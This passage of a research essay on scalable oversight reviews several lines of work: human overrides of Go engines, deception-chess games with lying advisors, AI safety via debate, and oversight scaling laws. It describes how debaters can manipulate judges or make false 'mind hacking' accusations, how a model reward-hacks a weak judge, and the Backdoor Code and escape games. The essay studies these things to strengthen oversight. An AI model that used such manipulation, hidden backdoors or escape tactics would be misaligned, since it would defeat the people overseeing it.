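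None of this shows whether a person can improve the play of today's chess engines by overriding them. The freestyle tournaments ended in 2008, and the later study used imitations of people, and engines that did not look ahead. Both also involved ordinary chess, where an engine's mistakes don't come from an opponent that has searched for its blind spots.

### Choosing when to override

A reviewer helps only if her errors are independent enough of the AI's. Suppose the AI misses 10% of all traps and the reviewer misses 30%. If their errors are independent, only 3% of traps get past both. But if she misses every trap that the AI misses, 10% get past both and she adds nothing. An opponent that knows the AI well will use only traps that the AI misses, so the reviewer's overall record matters less than how many of those she catches. In Go, even a novice who was looking for the ring would catch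 it most of the time.

She must also know when her disagreement is a sign that the program is wrong. A weaker player will often disagree with a superhuman program's moves, and the program will usually be right. If she replaced every move she disagreed with, the team would play exactly as she would alone.

Suppose KataGo makes 125 moves in a game, one of which loses the ring, and the reviewer objects to that move and to one in ten of the others. She makes about 13 objections, and one is right. A move she objects to therefore has about a 7% chance of being fatal, compared with 0.8% for any move in the game. If each needless override lost a point and a half, together they would lose about 18 points, as much as Shin's head start was worth. If only one game in a hundred contained such a trap, about one objection in 1,250 would be right.

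A reviewer who has read about the ring can do much better. She can ignore moves that look odd and object only when KataGo neglects a ring that the opponent is surrounding. Such rings are rare in normal games, so she would seldom raise a false alarm. But she knows what to look for only because researchers had already found the weakness. Against an unknown kind of trap, she would again have to judge which of many strange moves was bad.

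The machine shop's owner has a reason for her objection that the AI can check, unlike a Go player who has only a vague feeling about a move. In Go, the equivalent check is to play out the moves that capture the ring. KataGo's release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), describe an experimental feature from October 2025 that could use such a check. If a user leads the program along a line of play until it finds a good move it had missed, it becomes far more likely to find that move when the user returns to the earlier position.

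Used this way, the human's objection directs the program's search, and the program can test it before changing its move. A mistaken objection then wastes some computing time but doesn't lose the game. This works only if the AI can recognise the danger once someone points to it. KataGo usually can when the capture is one move away, but an AI can't look ahead from a contract in the same way to see the building come down.

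## Chess with honest and lying advisors

In November 2023, members of the forum LessWrong played a game of chess to see what happens when somebody tries to mislead the human, which nobody did in the Go and chess matches described so far. A weak player faced a stronger opponent. Three people who played better than either of them advised the weak player, but two of these advisors secretly wanted him to lose.

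Like the machine shop's owner when her AI proposes a clause and the buyer's AI tells her it is dangerous, the player must accept or refuse a proposal that he can't fully judge. But the game involves no AI that a human is meant to protect. The player chooses his own moves, his opponent is a chess program that can't speak, and the people who want to deceive him are among his advisors. Such a game can show how easily a stronger party talks someone into refusing good moves, but not what an AI would infer from the refusals, since no AI learns from them.

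### The proposal for chess oracles

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed the idea before the game existed, in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*. They suggested training computer programs to give honest or deceptive chess advice, so that people could practise dealing with *oracles*, AIs that can affect the world only by sending messages. At the start of a game, the player would receive one advisor at random, either a friendly one or one trying to make the player lose. Both would be far stronger at chess than the player. The player would know the odds of getting each, and a deceptive advisor would be likely enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it.

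The first players would also be programs, because the training takes millions of games. The researchers wanted to learn how likely an advisor has to be friendly before a well-trained player starts to use its advice. A threshold of 20% would be more encouraging than one of 40%. To check whether the player was using the advice, they suggested making it pick a move before it received any, then letting it keep that move or switch to one the advisor proposed.

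They expected both kinds of advisor to have trouble. A deceptive advisor that suggests obvious blunders loses its influence, but if it suggests good moves to gain trust, the player may reach a position strong enough to win without further help. A friendly advisor has to find moves that are strong and also look strong to a weaker player. It can't prove its good intentions by explaining them, because a deceptive advisor can say the same things.

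An advisor can sometimes prove its good intentions by passing up a chance to do harm. In one example, the player opens two of many doors, one after the other. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. The advisor knows where the prizes are and suggests a door each time. A friendly advisor suggests the door with the great prize first. A deceptive one would never do that, because it would give away the great prize just to withhold the small one. A player who finds the great prize can therefore trust the second suggestion.

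In a variant of the game, one of the empty doors hides a trap that does harm only if the player opens that door second. If the prizes are worth 10 and 1 and the trap subtracts 100, a deceptive advisor can come out ahead by giving away the 10 and then pointing to the trap. A friendly advisor would also point to the 10 first, so the player can't tell from the first suggestion which kind it has. If there are so many doors that a guess almost always finds nothing, following the second suggestion is worthwhile only if the player is about 99% sure that the advisor is friendly. Similarly, a buyer's AI in a long negotiation could concede generous clauses for weeks before asking for the one that matters.

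Miller and colleagues acknowledge that such games would not help people prepare for an AI that could get them to act against what they would ordinarily see as their own interest.

### The first game

The idea for the 2023 game came from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed chess with lying advisors to test whether people could use AIs for safety research without knowing which ones to trust. A forum user called Zane recruited players in a post titled "Lying to chess players for alignment". Zane barred the advisors from using chess engines because they were supposed to explain their own reasoning or pretend to.

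*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. The player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the advisors about 1500 to 1600. The opponent was Komodo 12, a computer player on Chess.com. Its official rating was 1600, but Zane estimated its real strength at 1200 to 1300. By the usual Elo formula, Alex would score about 9% without help against an opponent of that strength, and an advisor would score about 85%.

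Somebody outside the game chose Zane as the honest advisor and Adam Yedidia and a user called Aphyer as the liars. Alex and the advisors discussed the moves in a group chat for about two and a half hours. Alex won, but he thought there was a 70% chance that Aphyer was the honest advisor.

Three of his decisions show how the advice worked. In the first, he played a bad move recommended by a liar. On move 17, Adam recommended pushing a pawn deep into Black's half of the board (17. d6). Zane considered two replies, found that White would do well after both, and missed a third, in which Black attacked the bishop that supported the pawn. Komodo played the third. According to later engine analysis, White should then have retreated and given up the pawn, but Zane suggested a different continuation, and Alex followed it. Zane was the honest advisor, but he was not a strong enough player to catch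 the mistake or repair it.

On move 21, Alex considered moving his queen to the centre of the board (21. Qd5). Zane supported the move, and Adam seemed to agree. Aphyer also thought it was clearly the best move, so he argued against it. He told Alex that Black might trap the queen and that Zane was probably plotting to help Black. Alex chose a more modest queen move. When the advisors checked the game with an engine afterwards, they found that Black could have trapped the queen. The warning Aphyer made up had saved Alex from a move that might have lost the game, and it had gained him Alex's trust.

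The third was sound advice that looked like a trick. On move 30, Zane recommended pushing a pawn to a square where Black could capture it (30. f7), because this would lead to a simpler position that White would win. Everyone was suspicious of the sacrifice, and Alex moved his queen instead. The delay did no harm, because White was winning anyway and Alex pushed the pawn one move later.

Alex's approach explains how he could win while trusting the wrong person. He mostly tried to judge the moves rather than the advisors, and he found it much easier to tell whether a suggestion improved his position than to think of a good move himself. He also gave weight to unanimous advice, which makes sense with one honest advisor among three, because a move that all three recommend has the honest one's support. This would not have helped with the queen move, a blunder that two of the three recommended,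 including the honest one.

### The second game

Max, the player in the second game, was new to chess. He played against Komodo 10, which had an official rating of 1400 that Zane again considered inflated. The advisors were all rated about 1900 on Chess.com. Conor was honest, and Blake and Henri were lying.

Max lost. He was unsure how to read chess notation, which led to at least one wrong move, and he worried about running out of time. On move 22, Blake told him to capture a rook in the corner with his knight, while Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max captured the rook at once, Komodo took his queen, and the game was effectively over.

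Afterwards, Max was sure that Blake had been lying. He hadn't understood that there were two liars, but when Zane told him, he named Henri with 90% confidence. Max identified the liars much better than Alex did, but he still lost. Recognising a liar doesn't help much if the player can't judge the move or has no time to think about it.

The larger gap in skill also meant that the advisors could rarely talk Max through more than one or two moves ahead. They argued from general principles instead, and Conor found it hard to show why his suggestions were better. A principle such as "attack when the opponent is weak" can support either side of an argument, and which side is right depends on details that a beginner can't follow.

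Readers disagreed about whether Max's confusion over notation spoiled the experiment. One argued that the experiment should measure such confusion as part of its test, because people who rely on AI advice will also misunderstand things and run short of time, and good advisors should anticipate this. Another replied that a complete novice would probably lose even with three honest advisors. Nobody played such a control game, so it is impossible to tell how much of the loss was due to lying.

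### A warning works even if the player doubts it

Alex could think that Aphyer's warning about the queen was very probably wrong and still be right to follow it. Suppose that losing the queen would be as bad for him as losing nine pawns, and that playing the modest move when there was no trap would be only as bad as losing half a pawn. The possible loss from the bold move is then 18 times the possible gain, so by the same rule as for the contract clauses, he should refuse it if the chance of a trap is above about 5%.

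In the negotiation, the buyer's AI could use the same method. For each good clause it wants removed, it can suggest a way the clause might ruin the shop. It doesn't need to persuade the owner that strikes always protect her AI. She would end up striking many good clauses, even though she considered each one separately and believed little of what it told her.

A player who knows that some of the advisors are lying will also discount good advice. Suppose that Alex initially gives each advisor a 33% chance of being honest. An honest advisor recommends a strange-looking sacrifice on 5% of moves, because it is the best move, and a liar does so on 20% of moves. When an advisor recommends such a sacrifice, the chance that he is honest falls to 11%, so an honest advisor loses credibility by recommending the best move.

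Zane wondered afterwards whether it would have been better not to recommend the pawn sacrifice. But an honest advisor who recommends only moves that look good is less useful where the player most needs help, and hiding an opinion for the player's benefit is mildly deceptive. As a compromise, one reader proposed that the advisor name the best move, admit that it looks suspicious, and offer a safer alternative.

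### Tests with single positions

In a whole game, liars can give good advice most of the time, and a player can learn from how earlier suggestions turned out. *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, another post by Zane, therefore describes a planned version with separate positions and anonymous advisors. Each position would have one clearly best move, which players rated around 2000 could nearly always find but weaker players could not. The best move would usually depend on long-term plans, because a player can often check a short forced sequence without help.

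Richard Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, tried something similar, writing the arguments of two imaginary AIs himself. In the first position, three readers named the move they would play, and all three chose the liar's. One of them was rated 2100 and was a better player than Willis. Another had at first preferred the honest AI's idea, but the AI defended it with more moves than he could check. He decided the analysis seemed deceptive and switched to the liar's move, although he still liked the honest AI's. The result is weak evidence about lying, because the two moves were close in strength and Willis thought he had argued the honest case badly.

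The second position had a clearer answer. According to an engine, the honest AI's move would have left White about two pawns ahead, while the liar's would have left White two pawns behind. Readers could question both AIs. One reader asked several careful questions, became 75% confident that the liar was honest, and played its move. Either of the two moves he had considered on his own would have kept the game level, so he would have done better to ignore both AIs.

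His mistake was not asking the honest AI about the liar's claim that a certain capture by Black would fail. The AIs could only answer readers' questions, so the honest one had no chance to object. An AI that can comment only on its own proposals would have the same problem if an opponent misled its reviewer about something else. Letting the two sides answer each other addresses this, and researchers are studying how well it works in debates between AIs.

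### The limits of the games and proposed changes

Zane saw Alex's win as mildly encouraging but gave several reasons not to rely on it. The gap in skill was small, the game was short, and the liars had mostly given good advice in the first half. Aphyer had planned to build trust and betray Alex later, but he overestimated Komodo, which gave away pawns and collapsed before he could do much damage. He thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough. Miller and colleagues had predicted this problem of timing for deceptive advisors, and a more capable liar would judge it better. Zane also doubted that a hostile AI would save anyone by accident, as Aphyer did.

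There were only two games, and in a later comment Zane regretted never having organised more. Readers suggested several changes:

- Some games should have three honest advisors, to measure how much the lying matters.
- The player could have a single advisor with a secret goal and play ten games against an equal opponent.
- The opponent could be weaker than the player. A win would then prove little, but a loss would be stronger evidence that the liars had caused it.
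- The opponent could be a program trained to exploit human mistakes. Ordinary chess bots don't set traps, so the liars had to talk the player into an active error and couldn't just keep quiet while he walked into one.
- All the advisors could use chess engines. This might help the honest one more, since an engine readily finds good moves and refutations but does not invent plausible reasons for bad ones. It would also let the liars set deeper traps.

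Another reader proposed that the advisors play the position out against each other before every move, so that the player could copy whoever won. A liar could then win only by making good moves. Zane rejected this because the experiment was meant to represent decisions that nobody can try out first, such as signing the contract.

### Language models as players and advisors

One reader pointed out that language models could now take all the roles. Until recently, no program was an obvious choice for the expert, because chess engines don't explain their moves and language models played badly. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a small language model that plays about as well as a typical grandmaster and explains its moves and plans. QUEEN could be the honest advisor, and a similar model trained to mislead could be the liar.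 The gap in skill between the player and the advisors could then be far larger than the few hundred rating points between Alex and his advisors.

Experiments on other tasks have paired language models with honest and malicious advisors. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among websites with viruses, choosing the best offer among listings that included a scam, and picking the one code change that fixed a security flaw. At every step, the model received advice from another model, which had access to the right answer and instructions either to help or to mislead.

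Without an advisor, the models solved about 71% of the tasks. The table combines the average changes that Robinson and colleagues report.

| What the researchers did | Solved with an honest advisor | Solved with a malicious advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the advice without a warning | 91% | 31% |
| Warned the model that the advice might be manipulative | 76% | 49% |
| Had the model judge the advised action separately | 74% | 67% |

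The warning helped against malicious advice, but it also cut the benefit of honest advice from 20 percentage points to 4 or 5. On these figures, the warning is worth giving only if the advisor is malicious at least 46% of the time. In Alex's game, two of three advisors were lying, so his caution was reasonable even though it made him refuse good advice.

The models failed even though they could recognise bad advice. When asked to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), they gave honest advice an average of 0.54 and malicious advice an average of −0.47. The method in the last row of the table relies on this ability. One query extracts the action the advisor recommends, a second rates it without seeing the advisor's arguments, and a third chooses an action as if there were no advisor. The ratings gradually raise or lower a trust score, and the model follows the advisor only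 if this score is higher than the model's own estimated success rate.

This makes the method very conservative. In a task with a single decision, a model that expects to be right 70% of the time and starts with a trust score of 0.5 must rate the advised action at about 0.9 before it follows the advice. The method also relies on the model's ability to judge the action without seeing the arguments, so the model misses any useful facts they contain.

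In *Under the Influence*, the advisor always knew the answer. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) studied warnings in a game where the players had no reason to think that anyone knew it. Four language models each choose one of four rooms. Three contain food, which is worth most to a model alone in its room, and the fourth is a "death room", where a model loses a point. One model is secretly told which room that is. The others have some reason to distrust a warning, because it could be a rival's attempt to keep a food room for itself.

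The informed model was honest in 79 games, in which it warned a total of 237 models. About half of them voiced doubts, and 44% of these doubters later entered the death room, compared with 21% of the others. This doesn't prove that doubting caused the bad choices. But the honest warnings clearly did less good than they could have, since at least one model entered the death room in 88% of these games.

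The result changed when the researchers told all four models that one of them knew where the death room was, without saying which one. In the 229 games where the informed model was honest, a model entered the death room in only one. The announcement gave the models a reason to think that somebody could know, though it didn't prove that any particular warning was true. Alex already knew that all three advisors understood chess better than he did. He had no way to tell which of them wanted him to win, and a general announcement could not have given him one.

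## Debate before a human judge

In the chess games, the honest advisor was about as strong as the liars and could contradict them in front of the player. The owner of the machine shop has no such help, because her own AI takes no part in the conversation when the buyer's AI tells her that exit clauses invite lawsuits. Debate would give her a strong AI that answers the buyer's AI while she listens.

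Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method for training AIs on questions that people can't judge unaided.

### How a debate works

In the simplest version, two AIs see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. The game is *zero-sum*, so whatever one side gains, the other loses.

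In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether Bob's last statement settles the matter, not weigh everything there is to say about the two places, because each debater has picked the strongest objection it could find to the previous statement. Alice loses if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through the debate.

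The same approach works for questions far too large for the judge. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and Bob says that she is wrong. The judge can't count them. But Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and if her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too. Bob picks that half and Alice splits it again. After about 30 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

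Irving and colleagues generalise this in a theorem. A judge who can do only modest checking (in *polynomial time*) can settle the problems in the class NP if a single AI supplies the solution. With two AIs that debate perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which is probably a much larger class. PSPACE includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

If an AI has to act in the world, the method requires one debate per action, which for the owner would mean one debate per clause. Irving and colleagues expect to drop the debates after training, because an AI that has learned to win them should give honest answers without them. The shop's side can't train the buyer's AI, so it would have to hold its debates during the negotiation.

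### Telling a lie and refuting one

The method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say it takes experiments to find out whether this is true in a given setting. If it is, the best strategy for both debaters should be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and an AI that trains by debating a copy of itself may find that strategy.

The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" used handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels. Two debating programs saw the whole digit, and one named the right digit while the other named a wrong one. They then took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% if the dishonest side didn't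 have to commit to one wrong digit in advance.

The liar in this game could not misstate a pixel's value, and revealing pixels could not change how the classifier worked. The PSPACE theorem similarly assumes that the judge is a fixed procedure that gets every simple step right. An opponent that changes how the owner judges clauses violates this assumption, as well as the assumption of a fixed mentor in the theory of asking for help.

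Irving and colleagues had a related worry about human judges, that if Alice opens with a false statement the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. In the negotiation, the opponent relies on such statements, for instance that a careful owner strikes whatever she is unsure of. According to the paper, debate should work once judges are good enough, but nobody knows whether people are. The suggested ways to improve judging include majority votes, practice, and giving more weight to the better judges. The debaters would also try to influence the judge's biases, which helps only if a bias is easier to reduce than to strengthen.

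The claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one is also about debaters of equal strength, usually two copies of one model. The buyer's AI is stronger than the shop's, so refuting a lie would have to be easier by enough to make up for the difference.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. The AI must have become good at debate, and being good at it must imply being mostly honest. The AI must not become much less honest once it is in use, and the setting must tolerate some errors. A ten-year contract that can bankrupt the shop doesn't meet the last condition. One commenter in a forum discussion of the sketch doubted that two superhuman debaters would end up explaining difficult truths to the judge, and expected a "manipulation tug-of-war" instead. A co-author of the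 sketch was also unsure, but thought honesty has a better chance if a debater can lose the whole debate over a single inconsistency.

### Telling the judge to stop listening

Wei Dai raised a more specific problem in the comments on Michael Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019). The post describes an AI that answers a human operator's questions inside a sealed room and can earn reward only until the operator leaves. In the comments, Cohen suggested adding a second copy of the AI with the opposite reward, which would turn the arrangement into a debate.

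Dai pointed out that a debater who is about to lose has a strong incentive to accuse its opponent of "mind hacking" the judge, and to warn her that she will soon lose control of her mind if she reads any more of the opponent's output. The judge could ask the accuser for an explanation, but the accuser could invent one that manipulates her. She could ask the accused for a reply, but reading it is dangerous if the accusation is true.

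The owner would face this choice if the shop's AI told her to stop taking calls from the buyer's AI. The advice might be sound, but the buyer's AI could give her the same warning about the shop's AI. The chess game with Alex showed that an invented warning can work on a person who only half believes it.

Cohen proposed that if a debater suggests that the judge stop reading the other debater's output, the judge should stop, and a lottery should give the accuser a 25% chance of victory. A debater with a better than 25% chance of winning the argument would then have no reason to make a false accusation.

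Dai replied that this rule rewards real manipulators. If one debater tries to manipulate the judge and the other reports it, the judge stops reading and the manipulator still wins 75% of the time. Dai expected that either the debaters would race to manipulate the judge first, or one of them would try it, get blocked, and still win 75% of the time.

Dai and Cohen discussed only the 25% rule, but the argument applies to any fixed chance p. A false accusation improves the odds of any debater whose chance of winning by argument is below p. Manipulation improves the odds of any debater whose chance of winning by argument is below 1 − p, even if the other side always reports it.

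| Accuser's chance of winning (p) | A false accusation pays if the chance of winning by argument is below | Manipulation pays if the chance of winning by argument is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 25% | 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |

Suppose an accusation of manipulation gives the accuser a share p of the reward and the accused 1 − p. Any p above zero rewards a debater who is sure to lose for making a false accusation, and a low p rewards manipulation. Since p and 1 − p can't both be below 50%, a debater with less than an even chance of winning can always gain from either a false accusation or manipulation. Abandoning the zero-sum rule doesn't help much. If the accused got nothing, a manipulator would lose its share (75% when p is 25%), but a losing debater could then take away an honest opponent's win by accusing it.

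The lottery fails because a true accusation succeeds as often as a false one, so the outcome is no evidence of whether anyone manipulated the judge. In the same way, the owner's strikes are no evidence of a trap if she strikes traps and safe clauses at the same rate. To do better, the judge needs evidence from outside the dispute. Suppose she has an independent check that confirms 90% of true accusations and 5% of false ones, and the accuser wins only if the check confirms the accusation. A manipulator whom the other side reports then wins 10% of the time, and a false accuser wins 5% of the time. Any debater with a better than 10% chance of winning honestly should argue honestly.

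Such a check is hard to find. Earlier in the discussion, Cohen had suggested a second operator who watches the first for signs of hypnosis and can only end the session. Dai was less worried about hypnosis than about the AI persuading the operator to adopt a world view in which generosity towards the AI seems right. An operator who had adopted such a view might look normal, and so might an owner who had come to believe that every strike protects her shop. In the negotiation, useful evidence would have to reach the owner without passing through either AI. For example, the landlord could confirm the demolition, or a colleague who had no contact with the buyer could compare her recent strikes with her old ones.

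### Making the accuser argue

Cohen's other answer was that the accuser should have to argue its case. The judge would keep listening to both sides, and the accuser would have to counter the manipulation by pointing out flaws in what the other debater told her. If the accuser convinced her, the other debater would lose.

Cohen acknowledged that this works only if confusing a judge is harder than exposing someone else's attempt to do it. Dai thought this assumes that the judge is free of a large class of weaknesses. Some software has flaws that let an attacker take control of a machine just by sending it certain data. If people have similar flaws, the accuser's arguments can't protect a judge who is still reading the attacker's output. Dai found no argument for the assumption in the debate paper, and Cohen had none to add.

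*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a forum post on how debate might work, relies on the related assumption that every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad. But even if the explanation exists, the judge may not accept it. For example, an owner who believes her own AI is too eager to close a deal will discount its defence of the exit clause.

Limiting the length of statements might make manipulation harder. One of the debate paper's three authors agreed that a single short sentence is unlikely to take over a judge's mind, but thought that short statements only help and don't fix the problem. The owner could limit the length of emails and phone calls, but not of a contract with 200 clauses.

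### Experiments with human judges

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears a single advisor who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The owner is in a similar position when the buyer's AI phones her and nobody argues against it.

The early results were mixed. Studies from 2022 with one or two rounds of debate found no significant benefit for people who had to answer questions about a text they could not read. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate helped in a similar task when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported good results with language models as debaters.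 The judges had to answer questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read, and human judges did better than model judges under every set of rules. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes another finding from 2024, that judges agree more often with a stronger consultant and so become less accurate.

Two later studies measured people's beliefs before and after they saw an AI's arguments. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, with GPT-4o as debater or consultant. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, took little-known scientific and technological developments as their topics. They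 chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued both sides.

| Study | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges who started out right were also less likely to change their minds when a second debater argued for the right answer. In 140 sessions, a consultant argued alone for the wrong answer to a judge who had initially given the right one, and 51% of these judges switched. In the debates, where one side always argued for the wrong answer, between 12% and 20% of the initially correct judges switched, depending on how confident they had been. This is the best evidence that the owner would be safer if her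 AI could answer the buyer's. But both debaters were the same model, so neither was stronger.

Carro and colleagues found a larger gain, from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy, but it started below chance. A judge who gave up a false belief and then guessed would rise to 50%, so about half of the gain could come from doubt alone. In the negotiation, 57.6% accuracy would not help the owner much. If one clause in ten is a trap and she judges traps and safe clauses equally well, 13% of the clauses she strikes would be traps, compared with 10% of all clauses. At 41.3% accuracy, 7% of the clauses she strikes would be traps.

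Several judges did better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined independent judgements in a vote and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, which would raise the chance of a trap after a strike to 17%. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. An owner with two partners might therefore collect their votes separately, which would also mean the buyer's AI had to persuade more than one person.

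After a debate, judges' confidence was a useful signal of their accuracy. Those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. After a consultancy, confidence rose but accuracy did not. An AI that relied on its owner's confidence would need to account for whether she had heard both sides.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes a general belief or only the answer to one question. This matters for the objection because the opponent wants to give the owner a belief that she applies to every clause. Some participants read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as those who judged the debated claim, but this was not significantly better than guessing, so it remains unclear whether a single debate can correct a general belief.

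### Debaters who use manipulative rhetoric

In these two studies, the researchers assigned positions to the debaters but didn't ask them to exploit the judge's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of exploiting them in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They wrote debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit a known bias in human judgement, while the evidence stayed essentially the same. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and could earn a bonus by naming the culprit.

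The rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Because the researchers gave it to the honest side as often as to the dishonest one, the shift did not depend on who was right. In the negotiation, a shift like this would make the owner's choice of which clauses to strike depend less on whether they are traps and more on which AI argued more cleverly.

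The experiment did not test whether an honest debater can expose the rhetoric. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but kept the other side's unchanged, so that side never responded to the manipulation. Cohen's answer to Dai depends on such a response. Liu and colleagues also discarded any manipulated debate that had not shifted the verdict of at least one model in a preliminary test, so their figure may be too high for manipulation in general. It may be too low for a hostile AI, which would not stick to the facts of the story as the debaters had to.

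### Training against a fixed judge

A debater that trains against the same judge for a long time can find weaknesses in the judge that nobody put there. Kenton and colleagues trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They could check the answers, but the judge couldn't. When the model trained alone, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell.

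The researchers then had the same model also play a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained alone and 77.3% when the reward depended on the correct answer. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued.

But this worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critiques. The critic was meant to keep the judge from being fooled, but in preliminary experiments without a limit, its critiques grew longer. Because the judge favoured long texts, the critic soon won on almost all problems, which meant the judge was rejecting nearly every solution, right or wrong. This is the last step of the objection to human review, except that the judge here was a model instead of the owner.

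The owner's AI could do similar harm without hostile intent. If its developers had trained it to win arguments before a human judge, it might have learned to get her to reject whatever the buyer proposed. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate will probably lead to this kind of result unless developers restrict the players. A limit of up to 150 words was enough in their experiments, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors.

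A critic must also know something that the judge does not. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helps a weak judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The shop's AI may well know more than the owner about lawsuits over exit clauses, so it could help her with that clause, but it couldn't help her with the address clause because it knows nothing about the demolition.

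### Oversight success and the gap in strength

None of these experiments measures how quickly oversight fails as the AI being overseen gets stronger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games between language models in which a *Guard* tries to keep control and a *Houdini*, typically the more capable model, tries to escape it.

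They had many pairs of models play and recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini. From these results they calculated two Elo ratings for every model, one for each role. If E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H the Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard 400 points below the Houdini wins one game in eleven, or 9%. With a gap of 200 points it wins 24%.

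Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. They then fitted lines to show how a model's rating in each role of a game changes with its general ability, and the slopes differed a lot. In the debate game, where the Guard is the judge, better models made better judges, but stronger debaters were no more likely to mislead a given judge. In a game about hidden flaws in computer code, extra ability helped the Houdini much more than the Guard.

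The table shows the estimated success of oversight when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points higher.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one killer in the group through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that the Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
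| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

At this capability gap, the judge's verdict in Debate carries almost no information. Debate looks much better than the other games because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while a random player would almost never win the others.

Stronger debaters were no more successful, which is also unsurprising, because the two debaters in this game oppose each other and their strengths largely cancel out. The owner would be listening to a strong AI and a weaker one, and the debate game gives no estimate for that case. She would have more reason to worry about the gap in strength between the two AIs than about the gap between them and herself.

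The percentages come from the fitted lines and assume that the overseers may proceed in several steps. In this *nested* oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. If Guards and Houdinis of the same general ability are evenly matched and both improve equally fast, splitting a gap of 400 points into two steps makes things worse, because each step has a 24% chance of success and the chance that both succeed is only 6%. Extra steps help when the game favours the Guard. The shop's side can't put the buyer's AI through this process, but a developer might use it to build a stronger AI for the shop.

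Oversight can have a low success rate even when the Houdini is not good at deceiving the Guard. In Backdoor Code, the stronger models won more often because more of their hidden flaws worked, and those flaws were no harder to detect than the working flaws of weaker models. In Wargames, a third model made up the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. Engels and colleagues therefore offer a way to measure how oversight depends on a gap in strength, but their figures are specific to these games, and nobody has a Guard rating for a human reviewer.

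### Model judges as substitutes for people

Researchers use model judges because they can run far more trials with them. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human decisions and more than 75,000 decisions by models. Kenton and colleagues could train a debater against one unchanging judge for many rounds, more than any person could judge. Such experiments can show that a failure is possible, for example that a critic can push debate training into a state where the judge rejects nearly everything, but they can't show how often it would happen with people.

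Results so far conflict on whether people or models are better judges. People did better than models in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Rahman and colleagues found the reverse when they gave the models human-like profiles, with the models correct 78.5% of the time and the people 70.1%. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate helped people but had mixed effects on models. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

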